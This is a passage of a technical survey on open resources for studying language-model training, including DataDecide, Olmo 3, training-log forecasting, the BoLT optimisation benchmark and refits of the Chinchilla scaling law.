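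The fine-tuning table has one run for each combination of mixture and size, so the "best" mixture may rank first partly because of a lucky seed. This matters because the differences are small. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.19% on the mixture found by a search that used only the smallest model's results, and 59.35% on the mixture found by a search that used its own results. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such gaps can vanish with repeated runs. It tested 13 ways of handling data in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, using twelve seeds for each, and found no clear gain over sampling the data evenly.

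A table of real scores is still useful for studying what to optimise. The mixture with the best average over 17 benchmarks came near the bottom on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A researcher who cares about programming can change the target and repeat the search in seconds, as long as one of the benchmarks measures what they want. A later project, BoLT, fitted emulators to its own fine-tuning mixtures.

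### Releasing the models themselves

Outsiders who have the trained models can make measurements that the original group never thought of. With Pythia, which Stella Biderman and colleagues released in 2023, they can also study how the models changed during training. Pythia has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on a text collection called the Pile and once on a version with duplicates removed, which makes 16 models in all. Every model comes with 154 checkpoints, and the order of the training text is public, so a researcher can find the step at which a model read a certain passage and compare the checkpoints before and after it. However, researchers studying the choice of training data have only two corpora to compare.

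*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 25 corpora. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, led the project. Some corpora are well-known public collections, and others are variants that leave out code or Reddit posts, mix two collections in different proportions, or keep only the pages that a quality filter rates highly. The group trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter. Training took about 820,000 H100 hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

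The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, the group recorded which corpus gave the better billion-parameter models, averaging scores over three seeds and ten sets of multiple-choice questions, and then checked whether the same corpus also came out ahead with smaller models. With models of 152 million parameters (excluding the tables that convert tokens to numbers), it did for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these small models is trained on 15 billion tokens, while the largest models have 1.18 billion parameters and are trained on 100 billion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so one small run takes about 2% of the compute of a large one. Ranking all 25 corpora with one small run each takes about half the compute of a single large run.

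About 60 pairs are ranked wrongly, but some are probably near-ties. On most of the question sets, the scores of billion-parameter models that differ only in their random seed can have a standard deviation as high as two percentage points. With that much variation and three runs per corpus, a gap between two corpora would have to reach 3.3 points to be two standard errors wide. However, the 80% includes many easy comparisons between good and bad corpora, while a developer mainly has to choose among the best few.

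Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small model sizes and extrapolating, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one small size.

Because the group had the models themselves and not only a table of their accuracies, it could also try a different way of scoring them. Small models solve almost no programming problems, so their accuracy is near zero whichever corpus they were trained on and can't show which corpus is best. But the models still assign a probability to each correct program, and that probability is higher after training on some corpora than on others. Ranking corpora by this probability in small models identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs on two sets of programming problems, up from little better than chance. The change did not improve predictions for two sets of mathematics problems.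 Anyone can test other scores on the stored checkpoints without training a model.

### Releasing the whole training path

Language models usually go through several stages of training on different data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the material for every stage of two models from the Allen Institute, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training began with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions. The models were then trained on long documents, and finally went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The release includes checkpoints from each stage, the exact training text, the code and the logs. It also includes the 9-trillion-token pool from which the group drew its main mixture, so that others can draw a different one, and a 150-billion-token sample for people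 with less compute.

Training the 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. That figure covers applying the finished recipe but not most of the experiments that led to it. Few outsiders could repeat pretraining with a new data mixture, since the stages from pretraining through long-document training took 47 of the 56 days, but they can start from a checkpoint. The group did two midtraining runs side by side in a day and a half, including evaluations, or about $37,000 per run at the same price per GPU-hour. For that amount, a university group could try its own midtraining mixture on a model that someone else had spent millions to pretrain.

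The open data also helps researchers study reinforcement learning. Most such research starts from open-weight models whose developers keep the training text secret, and that text may contain the benchmark questions. If it does, reinforcement learning can appear to improve a model's reasoning when it only helps the model recall answers. Earlier work found that meaningless rewards could raise scores as much as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between their reinforcement-learning problems and their earlier training text, and released a set of models trained this way. Researchers can search the text to check whether it contained an answer.

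Other groups have since released different kinds of model just as openly. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model with 16 billion parameters that uses only 2.8 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The release includes checkpoints from every major stage, the data mixtures and the code. Outsiders can use it to study how a mixture-of-experts model develops during training, which they cannot do with the Olmo 3 models because those use all their parameters for every token. The report also documents training on AMD chips, while most of the projects described so far used Nvidia's.

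*SwaFlow* (2026) covers flow language models, which gradually turn random noise into text. It offers 386 complete training states, which anyone can evaluate or resume training from. The suite also includes the order of the data, and its code can regenerate the text used at any step. A researcher could therefore resume a run partway through with a different data mixture and compare the result with the original run. The training text is the main Olmo 3 mixture, whose licence allows redistribution, so comparing the two projects also shows how different kinds of model learn from the same data.

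### Forecasting the rest of a run

Logs are much smaller than models, and thousands of them are already public. A log typically records a training run's settings and how its loss or score changed over time. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can use the start of a log to predict the rest. The language model receives the first 20% of a run, its settings, a description and excerpts from the training code. It then predicts the loss or score at eight later points, from 30% of the way through the run to the end.

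The benchmark has 682 real runs. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning account for 150 each, mostly from organised projects in which researchers varied a setting such as the learning rate or the data. The other 232 were posted by 184 people on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

Zhao and colleagues divide each forecast's average error by that of the simplest forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If the forecaster's error is 0.10 and repeating the last value gives an error of 0.30, the ratio is one third. They take the geometric mean of these ratios, R, and report 1 − R as the forecaster's skill. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than repeating the last value, and a negative skill is worse.

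The study tested 11 language models against eight other methods, including formulas fitted to the start of the curve, models for forecasting any series of numbers, and predictors trained on earlier runs. The strongest curve fitter on loss curves was LC-PFN, a neural network that extends a curve without any information about the experiment.

| Test set | Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
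|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 150 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 150 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Community runs | 232 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The reinforcement learning scores cover only 133 runs, because the curves for the others stayed flat after the first 20%. The community run scores cover the 211 runs for which all the models initially tested on this set gave valid answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on every set except fine-tuning, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.65.

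For pretraining, a language model that reads the code and settings does only slightly better than a program that extends the curve, because smooth loss curves already contain most of the information needed to predict the result. Language models have a clearer advantage on the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, where the description accounted for about a third of Claude Opus 5's lead. Scores on community runs were low mostly because of poor record-keeping. These runs logged about 7 measurements in each stretch of the curve, compared with 59 for the organised projects. Thinning the organised projects' logs to match, with similar noise, reproduced nearly all of the drop in scores.

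To test whether forecasts could save compute, Zhao and colleagues replayed 85 pretraining runs in ten families. They let every run in a family reach 20% of its training, then continued only the one that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. For a family of eight, this takes 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 30% of the compute needed to finish every run. On average, the chosen run's final loss exceeded the family's best by at most 1% of the gap between the best and worst. Keeping the runs that were ahead at 20% would have required continuing a quarter or half of the family to do as well. The forecasts gave no such advantage for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

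In another test, the group trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs that differed in this change. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the change was the same every time. It stopped the model from updating the part that represents individual tokens, and a forecaster that correctly guessed this would do harm would get all 36 pairs right.

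Shared logs also improve the forecasts. When the group added the full curves of the three most similar past runs from a database of 1,726, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39%, compared with only about 10% when the database held 17 runs. The group also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on thousands of public runs. It matched the best commercial models on loss curves, but its skill on reinforcement learning was negative, and adding more runs made it worse.

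Forecasting still requires starting every run. Training all 1,001 mixtures of five sources to the 20% mark would take as much compute as 200 complete runs. Forecasting is more useful once small models have reduced the candidates to a handful.

### Do small runs say anything about large ones?

One objection to these resources is that their runs are tiny. The largest DataDecide run used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and GPT-4's training is estimated to have used nearly 30,000 times as many.

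DataDecide provides some of the best evidence on whether small runs can guide large ones, because it includes results for the corpora that a developer would have rejected. A laboratory usually picks a corpus with small tests and trains one large model on it, so nobody learns whether another corpus would have been better. Magnusson and colleagues trained a model of the largest size on each of the 25 corpora, so they could count how often the small runs favoured the wrong corpus. With scores based on the probability of the right answer, runs with 0.01% of the target compute identified the better corpus in more than 80% of pairs on several well-known benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and programming. That ten-thousandfold gap in compute is not far from the one between DataDecide and GPT-4.

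This makes it unreasonable to dismiss small runs for their size alone, but it does not show that the same pattern will hold over another ten-thousandfold increase in scale. The results depended heavily on the task. On ARC Easy, which has simple science questions, runs that used very little compute were enough. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves beat guessing. All the models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and future corpora may differ from these 25.

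Models can also be too small to rank mixtures reliably. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method that the Allen Institute used to choose mixtures for Olmo 3. They trained small and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. Models with 15 million parameters or more had a rank correlation above 0.89 with the large ones, while models with 1 million, the size RegMix had recommended, reached only 0.73.

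Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, found that the order of importance among sources of text in short runs reversed when they used ten times as much data. They were promoting a rival method that does not assume a stable ranking, and a few reversals are compatible with DataDecide, where one pair in five was ranked wrongly. Still, the two sources a developer is choosing between could be one of those pairs.

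Small runs also don't show what happens when a source runs out of text. Suppose a mixture takes 10% of its tokens from a source that contains 50 billion. A run of 100 billion tokens uses a fifth of that source, but a run of 6 trillion goes through it 12 times. Earlier research found that about four repetitions do little harm, and that the benefit of repeating text shrinks after that. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore limited repetition when they calculated the best mixture, which changed the recommended shares considerably.

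The Allen Institute developed the recipe for its largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Pretraining the large model took about 1,500 times the compute of DataDecide's largest run. The model beat other fully open models of its size on mathematics and code. But the institute pretrained it on only one data mixture, so it is unknown whether another would have produced a better model, or by how much.

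## BoLT: emulators and tables of language-model tuning

BoLT is a free set of emulators and tables for testing black-box optimisation methods on language-model problems. Four researchers at the National University of Singapore released it in May 2026 and have since revised and extended it. Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues (2026) complain in *BoLT* that most people who invent such methods cannot afford to run them on language models and test them on synthetic functions instead. One common choice is the Ackley function, whose graph has one deep pit surrounded by many shallow ones. It takes almost no computation to evaluate and its lowest point is known, but a method that does well on it may still be bad at choosing a language model's learning rate. Libraries of more realistic problems, such as YAHPO Gym, mostly cover smaller and older kinds of model.

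People who train language models also lose out. They often choose settings by rule of thumb and have little evidence about which of the many published search methods would do better.

### One round of Bayesian optimisation

Most of the methods Chew and colleagues tested are forms of Bayesian optimisation built on a Gaussian process. In each round, these methods use the Gaussian process to rate the settings they could try next, then run the highest-rated one.

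Suppose a search is trying to raise a model's score on a mathematics test. Before any trials, it assumes that settings score 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. It then runs one trial, which scores 0.30. Repeated trials of the same setting vary with a standard deviation of 0.029. The Gaussian process gives every pair of settings a correlation k, which is close to 1 for settings that are nearly the same and close to 0 for very different ones. After the single trial, its prediction μ for another setting and its uncertainty σ about that prediction are

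μ = 0.20 + k(0.30 − 0.20)/(1 + r)

σ = 0.10 × √(1 − k²/(1 + r))

where r is the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, (0.029/0.10)² = 0.084. With more trials these become matrix equations, but the idea is the same. A neighbouring setting with k = 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.283 and an uncertainty of 0.050. A distant one with k = 0.1 gets 0.209 and 0.100, almost what the search assumed at the start.

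An acquisition function combines the two numbers into one rating. The best known is expected improvement, which for a best score so far of b equals

(μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. With b = 0.30, the neighbour has an expected improvement of 0.013 and the distant setting 0.010, so the search tries the neighbour. It adds the result to its records and starts the next round. If a few more trials in the same area bring no gain, the uncertainty there shrinks and the distant setting becomes the better bet.

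The methods differ mainly in their acquisition function. Noisy expected improvement (LogNEI, which works with logarithms) allows for the chance that the best score so far was lucky. The upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. Thompson sampling draws one random curve that fits the data and tries its highest point. Entropy-search methods choose the trial that should reveal the most about where the best setting lies (PES) or how well it scores (MES and GIBBON).

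Chew and colleagues compared these with methods that use no Gaussian process. Two of the latter, TPE and CMA-ES, come with popular tuning software. TPE splits past trials into good and bad and looks for settings typical of the good ones. CMA-ES samples settings from a probability distribution that it shifts towards those that scored better.

### Four tasks

| Task | What the search chooses | What it tries to raise | Substitute for the real run |
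|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Seven settings for Qwen3-8B | Score on MATH-500 | Emulator |
| Data mixture | Shares of three sources in two stages, for Qwen3-4B | Average of three test scores | Emulator |
| Prompt | One of 5,014 instructions to Qwen3-14B | Score on MATH-500 | Table |
| Splitting the work | One of 379 to 919 ways to spread training over GPUs | Training speed | Table |

Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

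The fine-tuning task uses LoRA, a low-cost method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The search covers the learning rate, the batch size, the rank (the size of the added matrices), alpha (how strongly they affect the model) and dropout (the fraction of their inputs randomly switched off during training). It also covers how many layers get added matrices and which parts of each layer they attach to. Two variants allow cheaper trials. In one, the search can stop training early, and in the other, it can train the 4-billion-parameter model instead of the 8-billion one.

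In the data-mixture task, the model trains on about 5 million tokens of one mixture and then 5 million of another. Both mixtures combine examples of instruction-following, mathematics and code. The three shares in each mixture must add up to 1, so only four of the six shares can be chosen freely. The trained model is then tested on IFEval, which checks whether it obeys instructions such as a word limit; MATH-500; and MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. In one variant of the task, the search must map the trade-offs between the three scores, the clearest of which is between instruction-following and mathematics. In another, the noise depends on the mixture, because repeated runs vary more when the first stage has a lot of mathematics and few instruction-following examples.

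For the prompt task, Chew and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to write about 8,000 instructions for solving mathematics problems, in twelve categories. One category contained 1,000 deliberately unhelpful instructions. They removed near-duplicates, added well-known prompts from earlier papers, such as "Let's think step by step", and measured the model's MATH-500 score with each prompt. Google's EmbeddingGemma turned every prompt into a list of 768 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search uses either the full list or a shortened one of 512, 256 or 128 numbers.

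The last task, added in the revision, concerns speed. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, and there are several ways to divide the work. Groups of GPUs can each hold a copy of the model and process different text. GPUs can also share the arithmetic within a layer, hold different layers, or split up long passages of text. The sizes of these divisions multiply to the number of GPUs, so 64 GPUs could work as eight groups, each with four sets of layers and two GPUs per set. A poor choice makes GPUs wait for one another or run out of memory. The three tables cover Llama-2-7B on 16 GPUs (919 configurations), Qwen3-14B on 32 (379) and Qwen3-32B on 64 (780).

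Emulators suit the first two tasks because learning rates and data shares are continuous. They would not work for prompts. An emulator could predict a score for any list of 768 numbers, but most such lists do not correspond to any sentence, so a search could recommend a prompt that nobody can write down. The ways of splitting training are whole-number choices, and after ruling out unpromising ones, the group had few enough left to run them all. Each configuration needed only a short test, about 6 to 18 minutes based on the compute totals.

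### From real runs to an emulator

BoLT is built from more than 22,000 real evaluations, which took about 860 GPU-days on four kinds of Nvidia chip. That is some 20,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the 700,000 estimated at the start for the ten-method comparison. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, BoLT's evaluations would cost about $62,000. The GPU-splitting tables took more than half of the compute, though they hold fewer than a tenth of the evaluations.

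Collecting the tuning data took less compute because each training run could supply many data points. The group saved and tested a checkpoint every 200 steps, so a single run gave scores for several lengths of training. They also stopped many runs early and used the saved compute to try new settings. The 22,000 evaluations therefore come from a smaller number of separate runs, and checkpoints from the same run share its random variation.

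They chose the settings to run in three ways. They sampled some at random from the whole range. They picked others where a preliminary emulator's predictions changed steeply, since a small error in position matters most there. They also ran the settings that the preliminary emulator rated highest. This mix, like the one Eggensperger and colleagues used, gives the emulator data on both good and bad settings.

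The emulators are small neural networks. The first tuning emulator had two layers and 70,100 parameters, according to its model card, *hpo_qwen8b_emulator*. The revised one has three layers of 1,024 units and about two million parameters. Chew and colleagues chose this design after comparing twelve combinations of depth and width and finding only small differences.

The source code on BoLT's *Hyperparameter optimization* page shows how the emulator processes a query. In the first release, the best known setting had a learning rate 31.1% of the way along the allowed scale, a batch of 4 examples per GPU, rank 16, alpha 4 and dropout of about 0.087. It added matrices to 30 layers, at all four matrices of each layer's attention mechanism, the part that relates tokens to one another. A search submits this setting as seven numbers. The code rescales the whole-number settings to run from 0 to 1,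 so the batch size becomes 0, the rank 0.667, alpha 0 and the number of layers 1. It turns the choice of matrices into four numbers, 0, 1, 0 and 0, because the options have no useful order. Then it appends a 1 to request the full length of training. The network takes these 11 numbers and returns a standardised score, which the code converts back to an ordinary score of 0.346, meaning that the emulator predicts a model trained this way would solve 34.6% of the problems.

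In real training, the score for this setting would vary from run to run. Chew and colleagues trained 30 settings five times each and found a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points between repeats. The current software adds random noise of that size by default, according to BoLT's *Problems* page, so about two-thirds of queries for this setting would return between 31.7% and 37.5%, rather than exactly 34.6%. Users can turn the noise off, and researchers need to do so at the end of a search to measure how good the chosen setting is.

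The noise for the average score on data mixtures is lower, at 1.1 points. The May version set the noise at only 0.1 points for nearly all the tasks, so almost every score was reliable. That made tuning much easier than it is in practice, where a researcher who tries 50 equally good settings should expect the best observed score to be about 6.5 points too high.

Two of the other rules can give results that differ from those of a real run. When a search can choose the length of training, the code returns the highest score that the emulator predicts at any point up to that length, so longer training never looks worse, although with real models it sometimes is. When a way of splitting the work has run out of memory, it has no measured speed, so the table gives the speed of the most similar configuration that worked, along with a signal that the attempt failed. BoLT tells users to exclude such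 configurations when they calculate regret.

### What the searches found

On the tuning task, the Gaussian-process methods generally beat TPE and CMA-ES over 200 trials. CMA-ES was at a disadvantage because it cannot choose between unordered options, so it had to pick the target matrices at random. The Gaussian-process methods took roughly 4 to 13 seconds to choose each trial, compared with a hundredth of a second or less for the other two, but this difference is negligible when a training run takes an hour or more.

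No method performed best on every variant. Where the search could stop training early, PES and UCB reached the lowest regret, but only when the setting that controls how strongly they avoid expensive trials was 0.005 for PES and 0.05 for UCB. A researcher with a real model has no cheap way to find the right value, and a bad choice could cancel the savings from shorter runs. When the search chose between two model sizes, PES again came first and GIBBON second. Using the smaller model saved little here, since training it costs 53% as much as training the larger one.

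In May, LogNEI and the versions of MES and GIBBON designed for cheaper trials had led on these two variants instead. Between the May benchmark and the revised one, the group changed the noise, the emulators and the way they counted costs, so it is impossible to say which change mattered.

The project page for the National University of Singapore's *BoLT* features a result on data mixtures from the first version. NEHVI, a Gaussian-process method, mapped the trade-offs between the three scores as well as NSGA-II, an evolutionary method, with one fiftieth of the training runs. Methods that learned how the noise varied between mixtures did only slightly better, and only after about 100 trials.

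On the prompt task, most of the standard methods improved rapidly for about 50 rounds and then stalled, doing little better than random search. Each prompt is represented by 768 numbers, so with only a few dozen trials, most prompts are about equally far from all those already tried. This gives the Gaussian process little information on which to base its predictions.

Two adapted methods did much better by searching locally. One of them, dTuRBO, starts with the half of the table closest to its best prompt so far. It doubles the number of prompts it considers after three improvements in a row and halves that number after ten failures. When it could test five prompts per round, it found the best prompt in the table in all five repeats, with every list length it used. Part of this success comes from the extra trials, since five prompts a round for 200 rounds is 1,000 prompts, a fifth of the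 table. Random search with that many trials would have had about one chance in five of finding the best prompt.

The paper plots regret on a logarithmic scale, which makes the stall look worse than it is. The standard methods mostly levelled off between −3 and −5, or roughly 5 to 0.7 percentage points below the best prompt. On 500 problems, 0.7 points is three or four problems. The best prompt scored 81.0%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points as an estimate of its performance on similar problems. Picking the top scorer from 5,014 prompts also favours those that happen to suit these particular 500 problems. A prompt that scores within a point of the best may therefore be just as good on new problems.

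In the GPU-splitting task on 32 GPUs, the second-best configuration is 4.6% slower than the best. All but one of the Gaussian-process methods recommended one of these two in every repeat, while random search, TPE and CMA-ES sometimes ended more than 10% below the best. On 64 GPUs, the second-best configuration is only 0.6% slower, and random search did better than most of the more elaborate methods. It found the best configuration in two of ten repeats, while seven other methods never found it.

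Random search found the best configuration in two of ten repeats, about what luck would produce. Trying 110 of 780 configurations at random gives roughly a one in seven chance of hitting the best, and a method with that chance would miss it in all ten repeats about a fifth of the time. Random search's lead over any single method therefore means little, but the failure of seven methods in every repeat suggests a real weakness. Chew and colleagues think these methods reach the group of near-best configurations and then fail to explore within it. One of them, CMES-IBO, used 87% of its trials to retest configurations, because it was designed for continuous settings, where exact repeats hardly ever happen.

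Prior knowledge helped most on the problems with many near-ties. Some methods began with formulas that estimate each configuration's computing time, communication time and memory use, and two of these methods found the best 64-GPU configuration in five of ten repeats. But nearly all the methods were good enough on 16 and 64 GPUs for a company that only wants fast training, since almost every final recommendation was within 2.5% of the best speed.

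### How well the emulators match real training

Chew and colleagues tested the emulators on held-out settings spread evenly over the whole range, comparing the predicted scores with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.94 for tuning the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.91 for tuning the 4-billion-parameter model, and between 0.76 and 0.84 for the three data-mixture scores.

A high rank correlation over the full range of settings does not guarantee that the emulator ranks the good ones correctly. This matters because searches concentrate on good settings, and the ranking of two search methods depends on which finds the slightly better one.

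The paper has two kinds of evidence about this. The first is the rank correlation among only the quarter of held-back settings with the highest real scores. For the second, the group ran three search methods with actual training on each of the two emulated tasks, for 50 trials and five seeds each, and then used the emulator to predict the scores of the roughly 800 settings these searches visited. They report the rank correlation and R², the share of the variation in real scores that the emulator explains.

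| | Rank correlation, whole range | Rank correlation, best quarter | Rank correlation, settings visited | R², settings visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning, 8 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Tuning, 4 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Data mixtures | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.68 |

The mixture figures cover the three separate test scores, and the 0.45 is their average.

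The figures of 0.94 and 0.66 come from samples that are not strictly comparable. R² equals 1 − e²/v, where e² is the average squared error and v is the variance of the real scores. If every setting in a sample is fairly good, v is small, and R² falls even when the emulator is no less accurate. If the real scores had twice the standard deviation and the errors stayed the same, the R² of 0.50 would have been 0.875. Rank correlation can also fall, because settings with nearly equal scores are easy to put in the wrong order. The held-back tuning settings also include models that had trained for only a short time, which are easy to tell from fully trained ones. Among the settings with full-length training, the rank correlation for the larger model was 0.89.

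Noise in the real scores also limits how closely an emulator can match them. The tuning emulator's typical error on the visited settings was 4.4 percentage points, but each real score came from a single run, and single runs vary by 2.9 points. If the noise was the same for these settings, the emulator's own error was about √(4.4² − 2.9²) = 3.3 points, and even a perfect emulator would have had an R² of only 0.78. For the average score on data mixtures, the typical error was 0.9 points and the measured noise was 1.1, so noise could account for nearly all of the error. By this standard, the mixture emulator is better than the tuning emulator, although its held-out correlations are lower.

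An error of 3.3 points is still large for comparing good search methods, because the scores of their final settings can differ by less. Repeating the searches does not remove this error. If the emulator overrates one region of settings, every method that is good at finding high scores will end up there.

The group also tested the emulator more directly by checking whether search methods rank the same way with real training. After 20 to 30 trials, the rankings largely matched, both for tuning (Thompson sampling, LogNEI and TPE) and for data mixtures (Thompson sampling, LogNEI and UCB). This is useful evidence that few benchmarks of this kind have. However, the check covers three methods per task and 50 trials, while the benchmark compares a dozen methods on tuning and draws its conclusions after 200. In later trials, searches concentrate on near-best settings and the emulator's mistakes do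 the most damage.

Five seeds may be too few to establish how the methods rank in real training. Real training gives only noisy scores, so Chew and colleagues had to rank the methods by the best score observed for each. They tested this measure on the emulator by splitting ten seeds into two halves and ranking the methods separately in each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.51, even though nothing but the seeds differed. Ranking by the true, noise-free score of the best setting tried raised the correlation to 0.71, but that score is available only on an emulator. With five seeds and observed scores, it would therefore be hard to detect either good agreement or moderate disagreement between the emulator and real training.

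A stronger check would repeat the whole tuning comparison with real training, using 12 methods, 200 trials and ten seeds. The real tuning searches took 53 days on one H200, a chip one step newer than the H100, while the training runs behind the emulator for the same model took 31 days. At the searches' rate, the full comparison would need about 38,000 H200-hours. It would be more useful, and take less computing, to run only the emulator's top two methods for 200 real trials.

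The choice of emulator could also favour the Gaussian-process methods. They assume that scores change smoothly from one setting to the next, and a small neural network fitted to noisy data tends to give a smoother surface than the real one. Zela and colleagues warned about this kind of match between emulator and search method in their work on image networks. LogNEI's results in the real searches make it less likely that its lead comes only from the emulator. Researchers can test for this bias without training any language models, because Glow-AI's *BoLT* collection on Hugging Face includes the roughly 8,200 measurements for the larger model. They could fit a random forest, which gives a jagged surface, to the same data and see whether the same methods win.

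### Short answers and small budgets

Chew and colleagues made the language-model tasks simpler than real ones so that they could run this many evaluations. In the tuning task, they trained and tested the models on final answers alone, without written reasoning. Each run used at most about 9 million tokens, or 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest language-model run in *ScAn-Bench*. In the prompt task, the model could write at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while Qwen's developers allowed 32,768.

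These limits affect which settings come out best. The winning prompt was "Write the solution in a concise, technical style typical of advanced mathematics." An instruction to be concise helps when the model is cut off after 1,024 tokens, but a prompt that encourages long and careful working might win with a larger allowance. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the best instruction may change with the token limit. BoLT is therefore a poor source of advice on how to prompt or tune a model.

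The paper also describes the prompt test in two conflicting ways. One passage says the model was given no solved examples before each problem ("0-shot"), to maximize the instruction's influence, but the appendix says it was given four. Code comments on BoLT's *Prompt optimization* page say 0-shot, which supports the first account but does not prove which setup produced the stored scores. The discrepancy doesn't affect someone using the table to compare search methods, but it matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the scores or add new prompts, because examples can change both the model's accuracy and the effect of an instruction.

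Chew and colleagues reply that the simplifications do not affect the benchmark's purpose. Whatever the token limit, tuning still mixes continuous settings with either-or choices, data shares still add up to 1, and describing a prompt still takes hundreds of numbers. A search method that can't handle these features in BoLT will also fail to handle them in a larger model.

This is a good argument for using BoLT to find methods that break down, but a weaker one for trusting its ranking of the methods that work. That ranking also depends on how the scores are distributed, and BoLT's own GPU-splitting tables show how much. Although the three problems have the same kinds of settings and the same memory constraint, the method cKG did best on 32 GPUs, where one configuration stands out. On 16 and 64 GPUs, where several configurations are nearly tied, methods with built-in cost formulas found the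 best one more often. The ranking could also change between an 8-billion-parameter model that gives bare answers and a much larger one that reasons at length.

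## Scaling laws: refitting Chinchilla and the ScAn-Bench emulators

BoLT's searches look for the best settings for a model of a fixed size. Developers of a very large model must also choose its size, and they can afford to train it only once. Ranking options on small models worked fairly well for the text collections in DataDecide, but it cannot determine the best model size, which grows with the compute available. Developers therefore train many small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and extrapolate.

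The two best-known scaling laws gave contradictory advice. In 2020, Jared Kaplan's group at OpenAI concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann's group at DeepMind concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. In 2024, outside researchers worked out why the two disagreed, and others found a mistake in DeepMind's formula.

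### How the Chinchilla law divides compute

Hoffmann and colleagues' law is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test their findings. It predicts a language model's loss after pretraining:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would have, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.34, for example, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by 21%.

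Training compute C is about 6ND FLOPs. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. A developer with a fixed C must therefore choose between a large model trained on little text and a smaller one trained on more. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives the loss as a function of N alone:

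L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N and rearranging gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, in other words, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss exactly as much as 1% more text. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G(C/6)^a and D* = (1/G)(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). The exponents a and b add up to 1. If α and β are equal, both are 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in compute should buy a model ten times as large and ten times as much text.

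Hoffmann and colleagues' values were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. For the 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs used to train Chinchilla, the formula gives an optimum of 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. But Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter.

The Chinchilla paper estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in two other ways. In Approach 1, the researchers trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In Approach 2, they fixed several compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each budget, and found the bottom of each U-shaped curve of loss against model size. Both approaches gave an exponent *a* near 0.5 and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, while Approach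 3, the formula, gave a different result.

### Recovering the data from a chart

The obvious way to investigate was to refit the formula to the original runs, but DeepMind had not published the runs' losses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered many of them from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each run was a dot on the chart, its position showing the model size and compute and its colour showing the loss.

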